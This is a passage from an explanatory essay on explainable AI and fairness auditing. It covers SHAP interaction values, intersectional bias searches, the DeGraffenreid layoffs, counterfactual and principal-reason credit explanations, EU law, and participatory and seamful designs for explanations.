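0 − 0.75 − 0.667 + 0.917 = −0.5

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced SHAP interaction values, which split this amount equally between the two features. Race and gender get −0.25 each, which leaves −0.167 as the effect of race alone and −0.25 as the effect of gender alone. The four parts still add up to −0.917. When a model has more features, the method averages the interaction over groups of the other features, using a formula given in *Feature Synergy, Redundancy, and Independence in Global Model Explanations* (2021).

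Lundberg and colleagues applied these values to a mortality model trained on the records of 14,407 Americans. Ordinary SHAP scores showed that being male always raised the predicted risk, and the interaction values showed that the gap between men and women changed with age and was widest at 60. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) also warned that Shapley values and LIME mix interactions with separate effects, and listed interaction values among the remedies. So researchers without feminist premises had described both real weaknesses before Huang and colleagues published their simulation.

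Separating the effects also makes the averages less misleading. In the example, a Black man's race score combines −0.167 for race alone with +0.083 from the interaction, which cancels half the effect. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) suggests adding the absolute values of the parts before averaging. This raises the average importance of race from 0.11 to 0.19.

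Interaction scores are not easy to interpret. A white man in the example also has a negative interaction, of −0.083, but for a different reason. Being white or being a man is enough to guarantee a score of 1, so being both adds nothing. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) notes that users can't tell from a negative interaction whether two features substitute for each other or one removes the other's effect.

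Huang and colleagues write in a note that confirming the bias conclusively would take a new explanation method that could change two features as a unit. An auditor who can run the network doesn't need such a method, because they can submit each application four times, once for each combination of race and gender, and compare the outputs of the 480 runs.

### Technical XAI and integrated XAI

The simulation illustrates a more general argument by Huang and colleagues, who divide the work of reducing bias into detection, interpretation, evaluation and mitigation. For example, an analyst might detect that postcodes affect a hiring score and then have to interpret what that means. They use "Technical XAI" for the view that specialists can handle detection and interpretation satisfactorily without much help. On this view, other people may still have a say in whether a bias is wrong and what to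 do about it. Huang and colleagues found many papers about what different people need from an explanation, but no discussion of how those people could help find bias.

Their argument against technical XAI has four steps:

1. People can detect a highly context-dependent property only with rich and relevant interpretive resources.
2. Being a particular type of bias is a highly context-dependent property.
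3. Specialists who work alone will not always have the resources to design and use suitable explanation models.
4. Technical XAI is therefore not a reliable way to produce explanation models that detect bias.

Anyone can recognise a triangle by counting its sides, but nobody can recognise a king without knowing something about the kingdom. Huang and colleagues point out that a model's formula also needs context, because the same mathematical function could represent the effect of gender in one system and of experience in another. The formula also doesn't reveal that a postcode can stand in for race.

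The argument depends most on its third step. An explanation model simplifies, so it can show only the biases that its simplifications preserve. Specialists tend to have similar training and choose similar simplifications. Epistemic injustice also keeps concepts developed by marginalized groups from circulating widely. Huang and colleagues note that some specialists come from marginalized groups themselves, and they don't claim that specialists can never have the relevant knowledge.

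However, step 4 doesn't follow from step 3. A check that sometimes fails may still be reliable, so the conclusion needs evidence about how often specialists miss biases, and a single simulation can't provide it. Huang and colleagues reply that their case isn't contrived, because real biases often involve nonlinear effects, features that depend on each other, and small groups. That makes failures with averaged SHAP scores likely, but how many biases specialists miss depends on what else they check.

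Huang and colleagues propose replacing technical XAI with integrated XAI, in which people with diverse perspectives, especially members of marginalized groups, help design and use explanation methods. This would counter the epistemic injustice of excluding their knowledge. Integrated XAI would also use several methods with different simplifying assumptions, so that one could reveal what another missed.

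### Searching for the group

A specialist could object that a computer can search for biased combinations without consulting anyone. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, designed such a search. They start from a population in which race and gender are independent and each divides people in half. A model accepts only Black men and white women. It accepts 50% of each race and 50% of each gender, but no Black women. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering. (Importance scores would do better than acceptance rates here, since race and gender would each have an average size of 0.25.)

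Their audit looks for the group with the largest violation among all the groups that a chosen type of rule can define. The groups must be limited somehow, because any imperfect model is "unfair" to the group of people it gets wrong. They prove that finding the worst-affected group can be computationally intractable in the worst case, but ordinary learning algorithms often find it in practice. They also trained models to have similar false positive rates across groups defined by 18 protected attributes in a dataset on crime.

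Such gaps also occur in real data. Standard fairness algorithms often equalise results for each attribute but leave substantial gaps for combinations of attributes, according to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). *Intersectional Divergence* (2025), which tested models on COMPAS and two other datasets, reports that one model's bias by race looked small until the researchers also considered sex. With the standalone software toolkit *humancompatible.detect* (2025), a user can now use a few lines of code to get a readable description of a biased subgroup from a table of data.

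### Too few people to be sure

Small groups are a problem for these searches too. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) calculate that a modest list of European identity categories produces 2,592 combinations, many of which will contain very few people.

In the hiring simulation, the rejection of all ten Black women would not prove much by itself, because ten people is a very small sample. A system that rejected 72% of applicants at random would reject all ten about 4% of the time (0.72¹⁰ ≈ 0.037). That only just meets the usual 5% standard for statistical significance, and an auditor who tests all four groups needs a stricter one.

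Kearns and colleagues allow for this uncertainty by multiplying each group's gap by its share of the population:

share × |group's rate − overall rate| ≤ tolerance

If 28% of all applicants get a job offer but no Black women do, the left-hand side is 1/12 × 0.28 = 0.023, so the recruitment system would pass with a tolerance of 0.03. Himmelreich and colleagues object that the formula lowers the standard for the groups that may need protection most. A group whose share is smaller than the tolerance has no protection. The formula can also discourage companies from collecting data on a minority, because the same gap counts for more when the group's share is larger.

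Under one of their own proposals, an auditor calls a model fair only when the evidence shows that it performs well enough for every group. If a model is right about eight of the ten people in a group, their formula supports a claim of only about 59% accuracy, compared with 78% if it is right about 800 of 1,000. This protects small groups, but a company may be unable to show that even a good model is fair.

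When a group has too few people to analyze, an auditor who can run the model can change the identities in existing cases. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM GerryMandering*. They wrote descriptions of 10,000 fictional Indians with six identity attributes and asked 14 language models to rate each person's personality and mental health. Their main test had too little data to examine some combinations of caste and class. When they changed only the caste and class labels in otherwise identical descriptions, they found an interaction between the two in 12 of the 13 models with public weights.

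Rahul and colleagues also show that audits can find intersectional bias where there is none. Many audits flag a group if it fares worse than each of its identities does separately, which can happen when the separate effects simply add up. For example, if a model rates women three points higher on anxiety and Muslims four points higher on depression, a Muslim woman is √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the reference, further than either identity alone would put her. On artificial data without any interactions between identities, the usual rule flagged an average of 66 of the 738 groups. The researchers' own test, which compares each group with the sum of the separate effects, flagged an average of 0.09. It also found 84% of the interactions that they planted. It was less reliable when they rounded the answers to a questionnaire scale, producing at least one false alarm in a fifth of the datasets.

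Rahul and colleagues call bias intersectional only when it differs from the sum of the separate racial and gender biases. They follow the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who described Black women's experience as "greater than the sum of racism and sexism". An employer should also consider biases that simply add up, because a Black woman who faces both is still worse off than anyone who faces only one.

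### The General Motors layoffs

Huang and colleagues cite *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors* as a real case of intersectional bias. According to the Eighth Circuit's 1977 ruling on appeal, the company's St. Louis plant employed one Black woman, a janitor, before 1970. Until May 1970, the plant kept women off the assembly line except in some areas, such as the room that made seats and upholstery, where it employed no Black women. By late 1973 it had 155 Black women among about 8,500 workers. In January 1974 it laid off workers under a "last hired, first fired" rule that reached everyone hired after May 1968. The janitor was the only Black woman who kept her job.

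Five of the women sued. The trial court held that they could claim race discrimination or sex discrimination but not a combination of the two, which it called a "super-remedy". It dismissed the sex claim and said the race claim belonged with another lawsuit. The Women's History Network quotes a passage in which the court feared new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". The appeal court did not fully accept the trial court's reasoning, but it upheld part of the dismissal on other grounds after two new Supreme Court decisions. Modern auditors face the same multiplication of groups as a statistical problem.

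The layoff rule used only the date of hire, whereas the simulated network used race and gender directly. Interventional SHAP scores for race, gender and their interaction would therefore be zero, as the score for race was in the postcode example. Changing the race and gender on workers' records would not change who was laid off either.

A subgroup audit of the results would have revealed the pattern, since the plant's workforce fell by about a quarter while almost every Black woman lost her job. But to explain the pattern, an auditor would have to know why no Black woman in production had been hired before 1970. Huang and colleagues say technical specialists may lack this kind of background knowledge, so the General Motors case supports their argument better than their own simulation does.

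### Affected people or the concept?

In Huang and colleagues' integrated XAI scenario, a personnel officer tells the specialists about the history of intersectionality theory, and they realise that they should average the SHAP scores by subgroup. Nobody consults a Black woman. The simulation therefore shows that the concept of intersectionality is useful, but not that affected people have to take part, because specialists who have the concept can find this bias by themselves.

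Huang and colleagues reply that many biases are still not well known outside the groups they affect. Intersectionality was once an example. Crenshaw, a Black woman, developed the concept partly by analysing the General Motors case. They also mention the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, who discovered that facial recognition software had trouble detecting her dark-skinned face but not her collaborator's lighter one. Buolamwini was a technical expert as well as an affected person, so her discovery supports having such people on the team more clearly than consulting outsiders.

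Automated searches also cover only the attributes that somebody thought to record. Rahul and colleagues observe that most audits of intersectional bias in language models use Western categories such as race and gender. They could find the interaction between caste and class only because they had included caste. However, an auditor might learn about caste from published research without asking anyone it affects.

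In the General Motors case, all five women said they would have applied between 1965 and 1967 if the company had not discriminated. The trial court dismissed such statements as "conclusory allegations". An auditor would have found it much harder to learn about these women from applications, because people who never apply leave none to analyse. Population figures might have raised the question, since Black women made up nearly 22% of metropolitan St. Louis's population and less than 2% of the plant's workers, but somebody would still have had to ask the women whether discrimination had kept them from applying.

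## What does a list of features leave out for the person it is about?

The applicant with an income of 60 and three missed payments scored 20, and the lender approves people who score at least 30. The lender might write that missed payments lowered the score by 20 points and income raised it by 5. The applicant may also want to know what to change before applying again, whether they have grounds to contest the decision, and why the lender refuses people in the same position more often than others.

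### Advice on what to change

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) compares two ways of choosing a few features to show an applicant. A counterfactual explanation serves as advice by describing a change that would have reversed the decision, such as an income of 80 instead of 60. A principal-reason explanation, which American credit law requires, justifies the decision by listing the features that counted most against the applicant. The two can include different features, because the one that counted most may be the hardest to change.

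Counterfactual advice tends to assume that people can change one feature while the others stay the same. Suppose another lender adds half of an applicant's income to twice the number of years in their present job, and requires 40 points. Someone with an income of 60 and three years in the job has 36 points, and the lender can truthfully say that an income of 68 would have been enough. But the applicant has to do something to get that income:

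| Action | Income | Years in job | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 3 | 36 |
| Move to a job that pays 68 | 68 | 0 | 34 |
| Stay for a year and get a raise | 64 | 4 | 40 |

Because the lender also considers length of employment, the applicant who changes jobs to reach the recommended income ends up further from a loan, while the one who stays needs only half the increase. If the letter doesn't mention length of employment, the applicant can't foresee either result.

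It is also unclear which change is smallest. To compare income with years in a job, the software needs a common scale, which it usually takes from how widely each feature varies in the training data. Barocas and colleagues point out that a year in a job could be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in a competitor's. The two lenders might then give the same person different advice. Neither scale reflects how hard the changes are, which varies from person to person.

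Changing a feature in the right direction may not help either. A model could favour people who have spent two to four years in a job over people who have spent five or more, so an applicant who stays in a job to improve their chances could stay too long. The lender may also retrain its model before the applicant reapplies. Barocas and colleagues cite a proposal by Wachter and others that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, which the lender must keep even if the model has changed. Loans can also come at different interest rates, and if the lender chooses which rate its advice aims at, it could choose the most profitable one.

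The lender could give better advice if it knew more about the applicant's health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this a paradox, because the lender would have to invade people's privacy to support their autonomy. The lender could instead offer many options, or let applicants try out changes themselves, but enough of these answers would reveal the model it wants to keep secret.

### What good advice can hide

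Suppose the applicant is a woman, and the lender secretly uses a different formula:

credit score = 30 + 0.5 × income − 10 × missed payments − 10 if the applicant is a woman

She still scores 20, and the correct advice is the same as under the original formula. An income of 80, or one fewer missed payment, would raise her score to 30. But under this formula a man with the same record would already have scored 30 and got the loan. Barocas and colleagues warn that explanations designed to find the easiest change can conceal a decision that depended on race or another fixed characteristic, and can mislead people into thinking that the outcome was under their control.

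Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, describe a bank that refuses a 65-year-old applicant mainly for being close to retirement. The bank would have accepted the applicant if they had been five to ten years younger, or with $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income. A bank that reports only feasible changes will mention the debt and leave out age. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh object that this shifts responsibility from the bank to the applicant. They compare the bank to a landlord whose building burned quickly because its materials broke fire regulations. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had owned no furniture or books and had lined their walls with fountains.

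A complex model can have thousands of counterfactuals for one decision, so a company can keep looking until it finds one that suits it. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call this explanation hacking, after p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one produces a statistically significant result. They want developers to register the assumptions behind a method in advance and then report the results, even if they are unwelcome.

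Defenders of recourse argue that people need to know how to reach their goals to plan their lives. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh would still let lenders give such advice, as long as they call it a recommendation and also explain the main reasons for the decision. This seems sensible, but Sullivan and Kasirzadeh concede that they have no method for finding those reasons.

Ranking features by the size of their contributions would not be enough. If half of all applicants are women, the secret formula gives the applicant −20 for missed payments and only −5 for gender, so a letter that gave only the most influential feature would mention missed payments and not gender. She still has grounds for complaint, because her gender made the difference between refusal and approval.

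### What the law entitles her to know

For decades, American law has required lenders that refuse credit to state their specific reasons, mainly under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an anti-discrimination law, and Regulation B, which implements it. In practice, lenders give no more than four. According to the text that Barocas and colleagues quote, a lender "must disclose the actual reasons for denial" and may not leave out any principal reason. A lender would therefore have to list a deduction for being a woman in its letter if that was a principal reason, though a lender that broke the law by using one would be unlikely to admit it.

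Neither the Act nor the regulation defines a principal reason precisely. The official interpretation suggests two methods. The lender can look for the features on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for people who only just passed. Under the original formula, the average applicant has an income of 50 and one missed payment. Suppose the people who only just passed were mostly well-paid people with poor records, with an average income of 80 and three missed payments:

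| Comparison group | Income | Missed payments | Reason for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | +5 | −20 | Missed payments |
| People who only just passed | −10 | 0 | Income |

The two groups are different baselines, so the lender can give either reason and still follow the official interpretation. Barocas and colleagues add that it is unclear whether lenders use these methods. The official interpretation also allows vague reasons, so a lender can write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short.

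Even a vague list can help an applicant find mistakes. If the letter mentions missed payments and she has never missed one, she knows which record to dispute. She is much less likely to find discrimination this way, since she would need to know how the lender treated other people.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice explained this right in a February 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the agency actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, but the Court suggested that it might be enough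 to explain to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. A company that wants to protect trade secrets has to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

The Court is suggesting a counterfactual. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues shows that SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores are a poor way to provide one, but a credit agency can easily do so by running its model again with different data. The agency could still choose to vary income and missed payments and never mention gender.

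Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the organisation that uses an AI system, such as the lender. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to decisions based on most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including those for credit scoring of individuals, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

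It is unclear when applicants can start using this right. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general date of application, and Article 86 has no separate date. But in July 2026 the EU postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in the Official Journal of the European Union. Under the amended *Article 113*, the sections that classify and regulate the systems in Annex III apply only from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is outside those sections but depends on the classification, so a lender could argue that it owes no explanation under the Act until then.

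Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that today's local explanation methods could satisfy the Act, because these explanations may reveal nothing about how a complex model treats other cases. They think legislators can't have had them in mind. One objection is that an explanation of a decision only has to be about that decision. They reply that all practical methods calculate an explanation by running the model on other cases, so a good explanation should give us information about those cases too.

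The reply is convincing about methods but less so about the law. Article 86 requires an explanation of the main elements of one decision, and a court might accept a true statement that the lender counted three missed payments against the applicant. But if she wants to contest the decision, she needs to know whether the lender would have treated a man with her record differently, and an explanation that covers only her case can't show that.

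### Why lenders refuse some people more often

Suppose the lender ignores gender but still refuses more women than men. The lender could confirm the gap by comparing approval rates, but neither the rates nor the feature list would explain why the women had lower incomes or more missed payments. Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, argue that answering such questions can require a socio-structural explanation, which explains a model's outputs partly by the institutions, laws, norms and distribution of resources around it.

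They illustrate the idea with an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A teacher of fifty students decides in advance to award one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Someone explains that Mary got the A because she wrote an original and thoughtful exam paper. But several students could have done that, and only one could have received an A. The full explanation is that Mary wrote the best paper in a class where the teacher had allowed for only one A. Similarly, if a lender had only enough money for its hundred best applicants, a list of one applicant's features would leave out the limit and the competition.

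Smart and Kasirzadeh's main case is an algorithm that many American hospitals used to allocate extra care. Obermeyer and others found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The algorithm used the cost of a patient's care to measure how much care they needed. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, because of unequal access and differences in quality. The algorithm therefore underestimated the needs of Black patients, who had to be much sicker than white patients before it recommended them for extra help.

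A feature-importance method would probably have given past costs a high score, and that score would have been correct, because past costs are a sensible predictor of future costs. The mistake was to treat predicted cost as a measure of need. Importance scores can't reveal this because they divide the output among the inputs without testing whether the output measures the right thing. To find the problem, someone had to compare the predictions with patients' actual health.

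### Is this an explanation of the model?

A critic could reply that unequal access to health care is a fact about American society, not about the algorithm, because the same code would give the same score to a patient with the same records in any country. This is a good answer to the question of how the algorithm turned one patient's records into a score. It doesn't explain why Black patients with equal needs tended to have records that produced lower scores, or why an algorithm that predicts costs well is a bad guide to need. Those questions are also about the algorithm's outputs, and answering them requires looking at both the developers' choice to predict costs and the conditions that made it a bad choice.

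The objection has merit when a social explanation is too vague. Someone could blame structural racism for almost any racial gap in a model's outputs without identifying what produced it. The health-care explanation is better because it describes a mechanism that researchers could check with data on costs and illness.

Smart and Kasirzadeh's invented example of a hiring model contains both kinds of explanation. The model deducts 0.1 points for each year of a career gap longer than six months. Of the female candidates, 40% have such gaps, averaging 2.5 years, compared with 10% of the men, whose gaps average one year. The average deduction is therefore 0.4 × 2.5 × 0.1 = 0.1 points for women and 0.01 for men. Norms about who looks after children explain why the gaps differ, and the formula shows how the gaps affect the scores. They also say that the model disadvantages women because it ignores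 where candidates live, although family duties limit how far many women can travel to work. This may be a good reason to change the model, but without more detail it doesn't explain why any woman's score is low.

Socio-structural explanations are not useful in every case, and good ones require knowledge of society that many developers lack or have no time or incentive to use.

### Fixing the system or changing society

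The cause of a bias matters to anyone who wants to remove the bias. In *From Explaining to Diagnosing*, Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh (2025) propose RR-XAI, a framework for sorting causes. The two Rs stand for recognition and redistribution, two parts of justice in the work of the philosopher Nancy Fraser. Recognition means acknowledging and respecting people's different identities, for example by challenging stereotypes. Redistribution means changing how society shares out material resources.

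The framework also uses a classification of biases by the mathematician Paola Lopez, who studied an Austrian algorithm for predicting job seekers' chances of finding work. Using data from before the Covid pandemic to predict chances afterwards would be a technical bias, which does not stem from social inequality. Recording gender as only male or female, although Austrian law recognises other identities, is a socio-technical bias, because inequality has distorted the data. The lower predicted chances of women, older people and people from outside the EU reflect a societal bias, because the data correctly record an unjust situation. Lopez suggests that such predictions could be used to expose inequality rather than to decide who gets help.

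Someone who receives an explanation can work through three questions:

1. Does it reveal that the system relies on an identity category, such as gender, or on a proxy for one?
2. If so, does this misrepresent reality?
3. If it does, is structural inequality the cause?

If all three answers are yes, the bias is socio-technical. Fahimi and colleagues connect this type with recognition, and the remedies are to repair the system or bring a legal claim. If the system relies on an identity category or proxy without misrepresenting reality, the bias is societal. They connect this type with redistribution, which calls for political change.

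They apply the questions to two invented letters. In one, a technology company tells a rejected job applicant that one of the three main reasons was "you went to an all-female college". That reason is an obvious proxy for gender, and the company could rebalance its training data. The letter could also help the applicant in court. Under EU anti-discrimination law, if she can establish a presumption of discrimination, the company has to prove that it did not discriminate.

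The other letter is from a bank, which gives the lack of a real estate loan as one of its three main reasons for refusing credit. The applicant would need to know about the gap in property ownership between men and women to recognise this as a proxy for gender. Fahimi and colleagues call the bias societal, because property ownership is a lawful and accurate indicator of financial reliability. If they are right, the applicant has learned something about society but has no claim against the bank.

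The distinction between the two cases is shaky. Few women have worked in technology, so the company's data may describe the past as accurately as the bank's data do. Fahimi and colleagues say that the hiring system deviates from a version of reality defined by anti-discrimination law, which forbids employers to use gender. The second question is therefore partly about what the law allows, whereas in the bank's case they also rely on what the data correctly predict. They admit that the hiring bias could also count as societal, and that the choice of label reflects a commitment to a particular version of reality.

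The classification could also give institutions an excuse not to act. A bank might respond to a finding of societal bias by saying that it can do nothing until society changes. Fahimi and colleagues reject this and say that such a finding can justify demands on the institution, including that it stop using the system. In the hospital algorithm, for example, the cost data were accurate and the inequality behind them was real, but developers could still have chosen a better measure of need.

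A reader using the framework would also have missed the problem in the hospital case if they had only a list of importance scores. Someone who doesn't know about unequal access to care wouldn't recognize "past costs" as a proxy for race, so they would answer no to the first question and stop.

Fahimi and colleagues acknowledge that people need background knowledge, time and money to act on an explanation. They suggest that applicants share their refusal letters with civil society organisations, some of which already collect cases of algorithmic discrimination. An organisation with many letters might notice that lenders keep giving women the same reason. But to find out whether lenders refuse women more often, it would also need to know about successful applicants, who don't receive refusal letters.

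## What context-sensitive alternatives have been proposed?

To address these criticisms, the lender could change who designs its explanations, what they show, how people use them or how its staff plan the work. Researchers have proposed all four changes, but mostly as sketches that nobody has yet tried on a real decision.

### Who takes part

Hancox-Li and Kumar want marginalized people to help design explanations, especially when an algorithm allocates something those people depend on, such as housing or health care. They cite the design researcher Shaowen Bardzell, who argues that one knower can't substitute for another. A data scientist therefore can't work out alone what a rejected tenant needs to know. Huang and colleagues propose much the same in their integrated XAI. A lender following this advice would involve people it had rejected in choosing an explanation method. If those applicants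 cared most about whether to reapply next year, the lender would have little reason to start with SHAP.

Klumbytė, Piehl and Draude (2023), in *Towards Feminist Intersectional XAI*, want explanations to give people "response-ability", the ability to evaluate an AI system critically and respond to it. Designers would ask who benefits from an explanation, whose perspective it takes, who can use it and what it leaves out, and would also explain why the organisation uses the system at all. By this standard, a letter that accurately explains a decision fails if the applicant can do nothing with it. Klumbytė and colleagues also want AI systems and their explanations to actively reduce inequality, which is a demanding goal for a letter. They leave open whether anyone can turn their principles into a method, and whether profit-making companies would use it.

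People who suspect discrimination often ask whether a man in their place would have received the same treatment. In *Careful Explanations*, State and Fahimi point out that XAI methods can now test this for a model's decisions. They worry that the result then counts as technical knowledge, which people outside computer science find hard to contest. They propose treating explanation as a form of care work, which society often fails to notice. Their short 2023 workshop paper mainly poses questions, such as what a feminist explanation could look like. Two years later, they and Kasirzadeh published the framework for sorting biases by recognition and redistribution.

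Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, gives an example of such unnoticed work. He interviewed 75 technologists, including a machine-learning engineer who was the only woman on her team. After she once had to work out the steps for releasing a product, which often include ethics questionnaires, her colleagues left that job to her. Widder also found that ethical concerns gained some legitimacy when people expressed them in numbers, while colleagues often dismissed concerns based on lived experience. Inviting rejected applicants to a meeting will achieve little if the engineers listen only to statistics. Widder would keep measurement, and he acknowledges how much attention Buolamwini and Gebru's figures on facial recognition errors received, but he asks for "humble technical practices" that make clear what their numbers can't show.

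Participation can also exploit the people who take part. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation washing", in which an organisation uses other people's involvement to make a project look legitimate. They distinguish three forms of participation:

- Participation as work includes labelling images or solving the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. People often do this without knowing that it improves somebody's model.
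- Participation as consultation means short projects, such as a workshop. Some cities require workshops before they approve a building project, and the experts may then ignore what they hear.
- Participation as justice means a long partnership that deals with the causes of harm.

A well-intentioned project can still exploit the people who take part. To balance its data, Google sent contractors to photograph the faces of people from minority groups and offered them nominal rewards for signing consent forms. Sloane and colleagues note that people in such projects often have little power to refuse the money and may not learn what the project is for. They recommend getting participants' consent, paying them, and letting them opt out. They also count resistance as participation, as when tenants in Brooklyn fought their landlord's plan for facial recognition. A lender that asks applicants only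 to improve the wording of its letters gives them no way to object to the model.

Cost is a harder problem. Companies may pay for consultation early in a product's development, but they expect to sell the product in new places without paying for more consultation. An explanation that applicants helped design in one city may not suit applicants elsewhere. Klumbytė and colleagues accept this and want feminist XAI to resist scaling up. That is feasible for a hospital or a single lender, but much less so for a company that sells one explanation package to hundreds of lenders.

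### What the display shows

Designers of everyday computing use "seamful" for technology that lets people see its gaps and limits. The standard example is a map of where a building's Wi-Fi is weak, which helps people choose where to sit. Hancox-Li and Kumar would apply the idea to importance charts, mainly to stop data scientists from trusting them too much. They suggest three changes:

1. Block the obvious reading when it is misleading. For classifiers, SHAP software often reports scores in log-odds, which many people read as if they were probabilities. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but one of 95% only to 98%.
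2. Make the chart look less authoritative, for example by drawing the scores of strongly correlated features as less certain. An unfamiliar form can also help. One art project represented the kinds of email a person received by the shape of a plant.
3. Show several explanations together and help the reader see how they differ.

The lender's chart for the applicant with an income of 60 and three missed payments currently has a short bar to the right (+5) and a long bar to the left (−20). Suppose that income and missed payments are correlated. Applicants who earn 60 have missed half a payment on average, and those who have missed three payments earn 40 on average. Learning the applicant's income then raises the best guess at the credit score from 35 to 45, while learning about the missed payments lowers it from 35 to 10. The observational Shapley values are +10 and −25. A seamful chart could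 show these next to the original scores and the comparison with people who only just passed:

| Comparison | Income | Missed payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant, features treated as unrelated | +5 | −20 | −15 |
| Average applicant, correlation included | +10 | −25 | −15 |
| People who only just passed | −10 | 0 | −10 |

A line could join the two features to show that they are correlated. An engineer who saw this chart would be less likely to conclude that income simply helped the applicant, because the income bar changes direction in the third row. But blurring the end of the missed-payments bar between −20 and −25, as the second suggestion implies, would be a mistake. Readers would take the blur for measurement error, when both numbers are exact answers to different questions.

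The applicant might find this chart worse than the old one, because a lender could send all three rows, say that explanations are always open to interpretation, and avoid giving a reason. American lenders must state specific reasons, and this case has a clear one, since one fewer missed payment would have been enough. The ambiguous chart is better suited to the engineers, for whom Hancox-Li and Kumar mainly intended it.

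*Seamful XAI* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2022) uses "seam" differently, to mean a mismatch between what developers assumed about an AI system and the conditions in which people use it. In the paper's example, a loan officer, Nadia, sees that the software has rejected Ahmed, one of the bank's best customers, and nothing in the feature-level explanation looks wrong. The software still applies a limit of three active loans, although new regulations allow five, and Ahmed has four. Even a chart that correctly attributed the rejection to his four loans would not have shown Nadia that the limit had changed. If she knew, she could ask for a manual review.

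A development team would look for such mismatches in four steps:

1. Imagine a failure, such as the rejection of a good customer.
2. Ask what the team could do to cause it on purpose, at each stage from collecting data to maintaining the system.
3. Write down each mismatch as an expectation and a reality, such as "three loans" and "five loans".
4. Show the loan officer only those mismatches that would help them act on the software's recommendation, reject it or adapt it.

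Ehsan and colleagues tried this with 43 people, mostly designers, researchers and data scientists, along with five loan officers. The participants came up with 85 mismatches and chose to reveal 47. Of these, 35 arose after deployment, though three of the six stages on the worksheet concerned deployment. No loan applicants took part, and the displays were for loan officers.

The loan limit is a definite fact that anyone can check, so this kind of seamful design gives a company less room to be evasive. But the fourth step allows the team to hide things. *Seamful XAI* suggests that a team with too many mismatches could rank them by how well they fit its business goals. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) recommends revealing what helps people understand the system and concealing what distracts them, and a lender may consider its own mistakes a distraction. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts a method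 for studying the inside of language models for non-experts, treats what to conceal as a design decision just as much as what to reveal. Applicants therefore have reason to want a say in both what the lender hides and what it shows.

### How people use it

With most explanation tools, the user picks a type of explanation and gets a chart. Hancox-Li and Kumar want something closer to a conversation. They cite the historian of science Evelyn Fox Keller, who attributed Barbara McClintock's discoveries about maize genetics partly to her refusal to treat the plants as passive objects. A user can interact with a model by changing its inputs and seeing how it responds, which Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend on mathematical grounds.

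Hancox-Li and Kumar describe Gamut, an existing interactive display for exploring additive models, and suggest also letting users help design the explanation method. *Explainability Pitfalls* proposes asking users what-if questions to make them think. *Sensible AI* (2022) suggests prompting a doctor who is looking at a predicted diagnosis to view similar patients with different diagnoses, but warns against overloading people with features and information.

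With an interactive tool, a rejected applicant could choose the comparison group, rule out changes that are impossible for her, and test others. The lender's secret formula penalises women, so she could switch the gender field and see that a man with her record would have got the loan. But she could discover this only if the lender let her change that field, and if she had time to experiment and thought to try gender. The lender could reduce this burden by running a standard set of such questions for every applicant and printing the answers in the letter. A fixed set would also reveal less of the model than unlimited questions.

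### How the team plans the work

Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, propose that teams answer three questions before they build anything: who needs the explanation, what it should explain, and how to deliver it. They divide the possible audiences into four groups:

| Group | Examples | Knowledge of the subject | Technical knowledge | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Engineers | Low | High | Debug and improve the model |
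| Operators | Doctors, bankers | High | Low | Use the output in a decision |
| Validators | Auditors | Medium | Medium | Check fairness and compliance |
| Subjects | Patients, customers | Low | Low | Understand, contest or trust a decision |

The team settles what to explain by deciding whether to cover one output or the model's general behaviour, and whether to describe that behaviour or the model's internal mechanism. It also considers how much access it has to the model and how much computing power it can use. The explanation can then take the form of numbers, pictures, text or an interactive tool.

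A standpoint theorist would object to the last row of the table. Patients and customers may know little about medicine or banking, but they know things about their own circumstances that doctors and bankers don't. A team that rates their knowledge as low is unlikely to ask them what the model leaves out.

Dhar and colleagues apply their questions to a hypothetical hospital, where a model predicts whether patients with heart failure will be readmitted within 30 days. The explanation is for a clinician who must decide whether to intervene, and the hospital has little money for it. After working through the questions, they still choose SHAP and a ranked bar chart, the most conventional display in the field. The chart shows a recent emergency admission (+0.24), low sodium (+0.18) and high blood pressure (+0.15).

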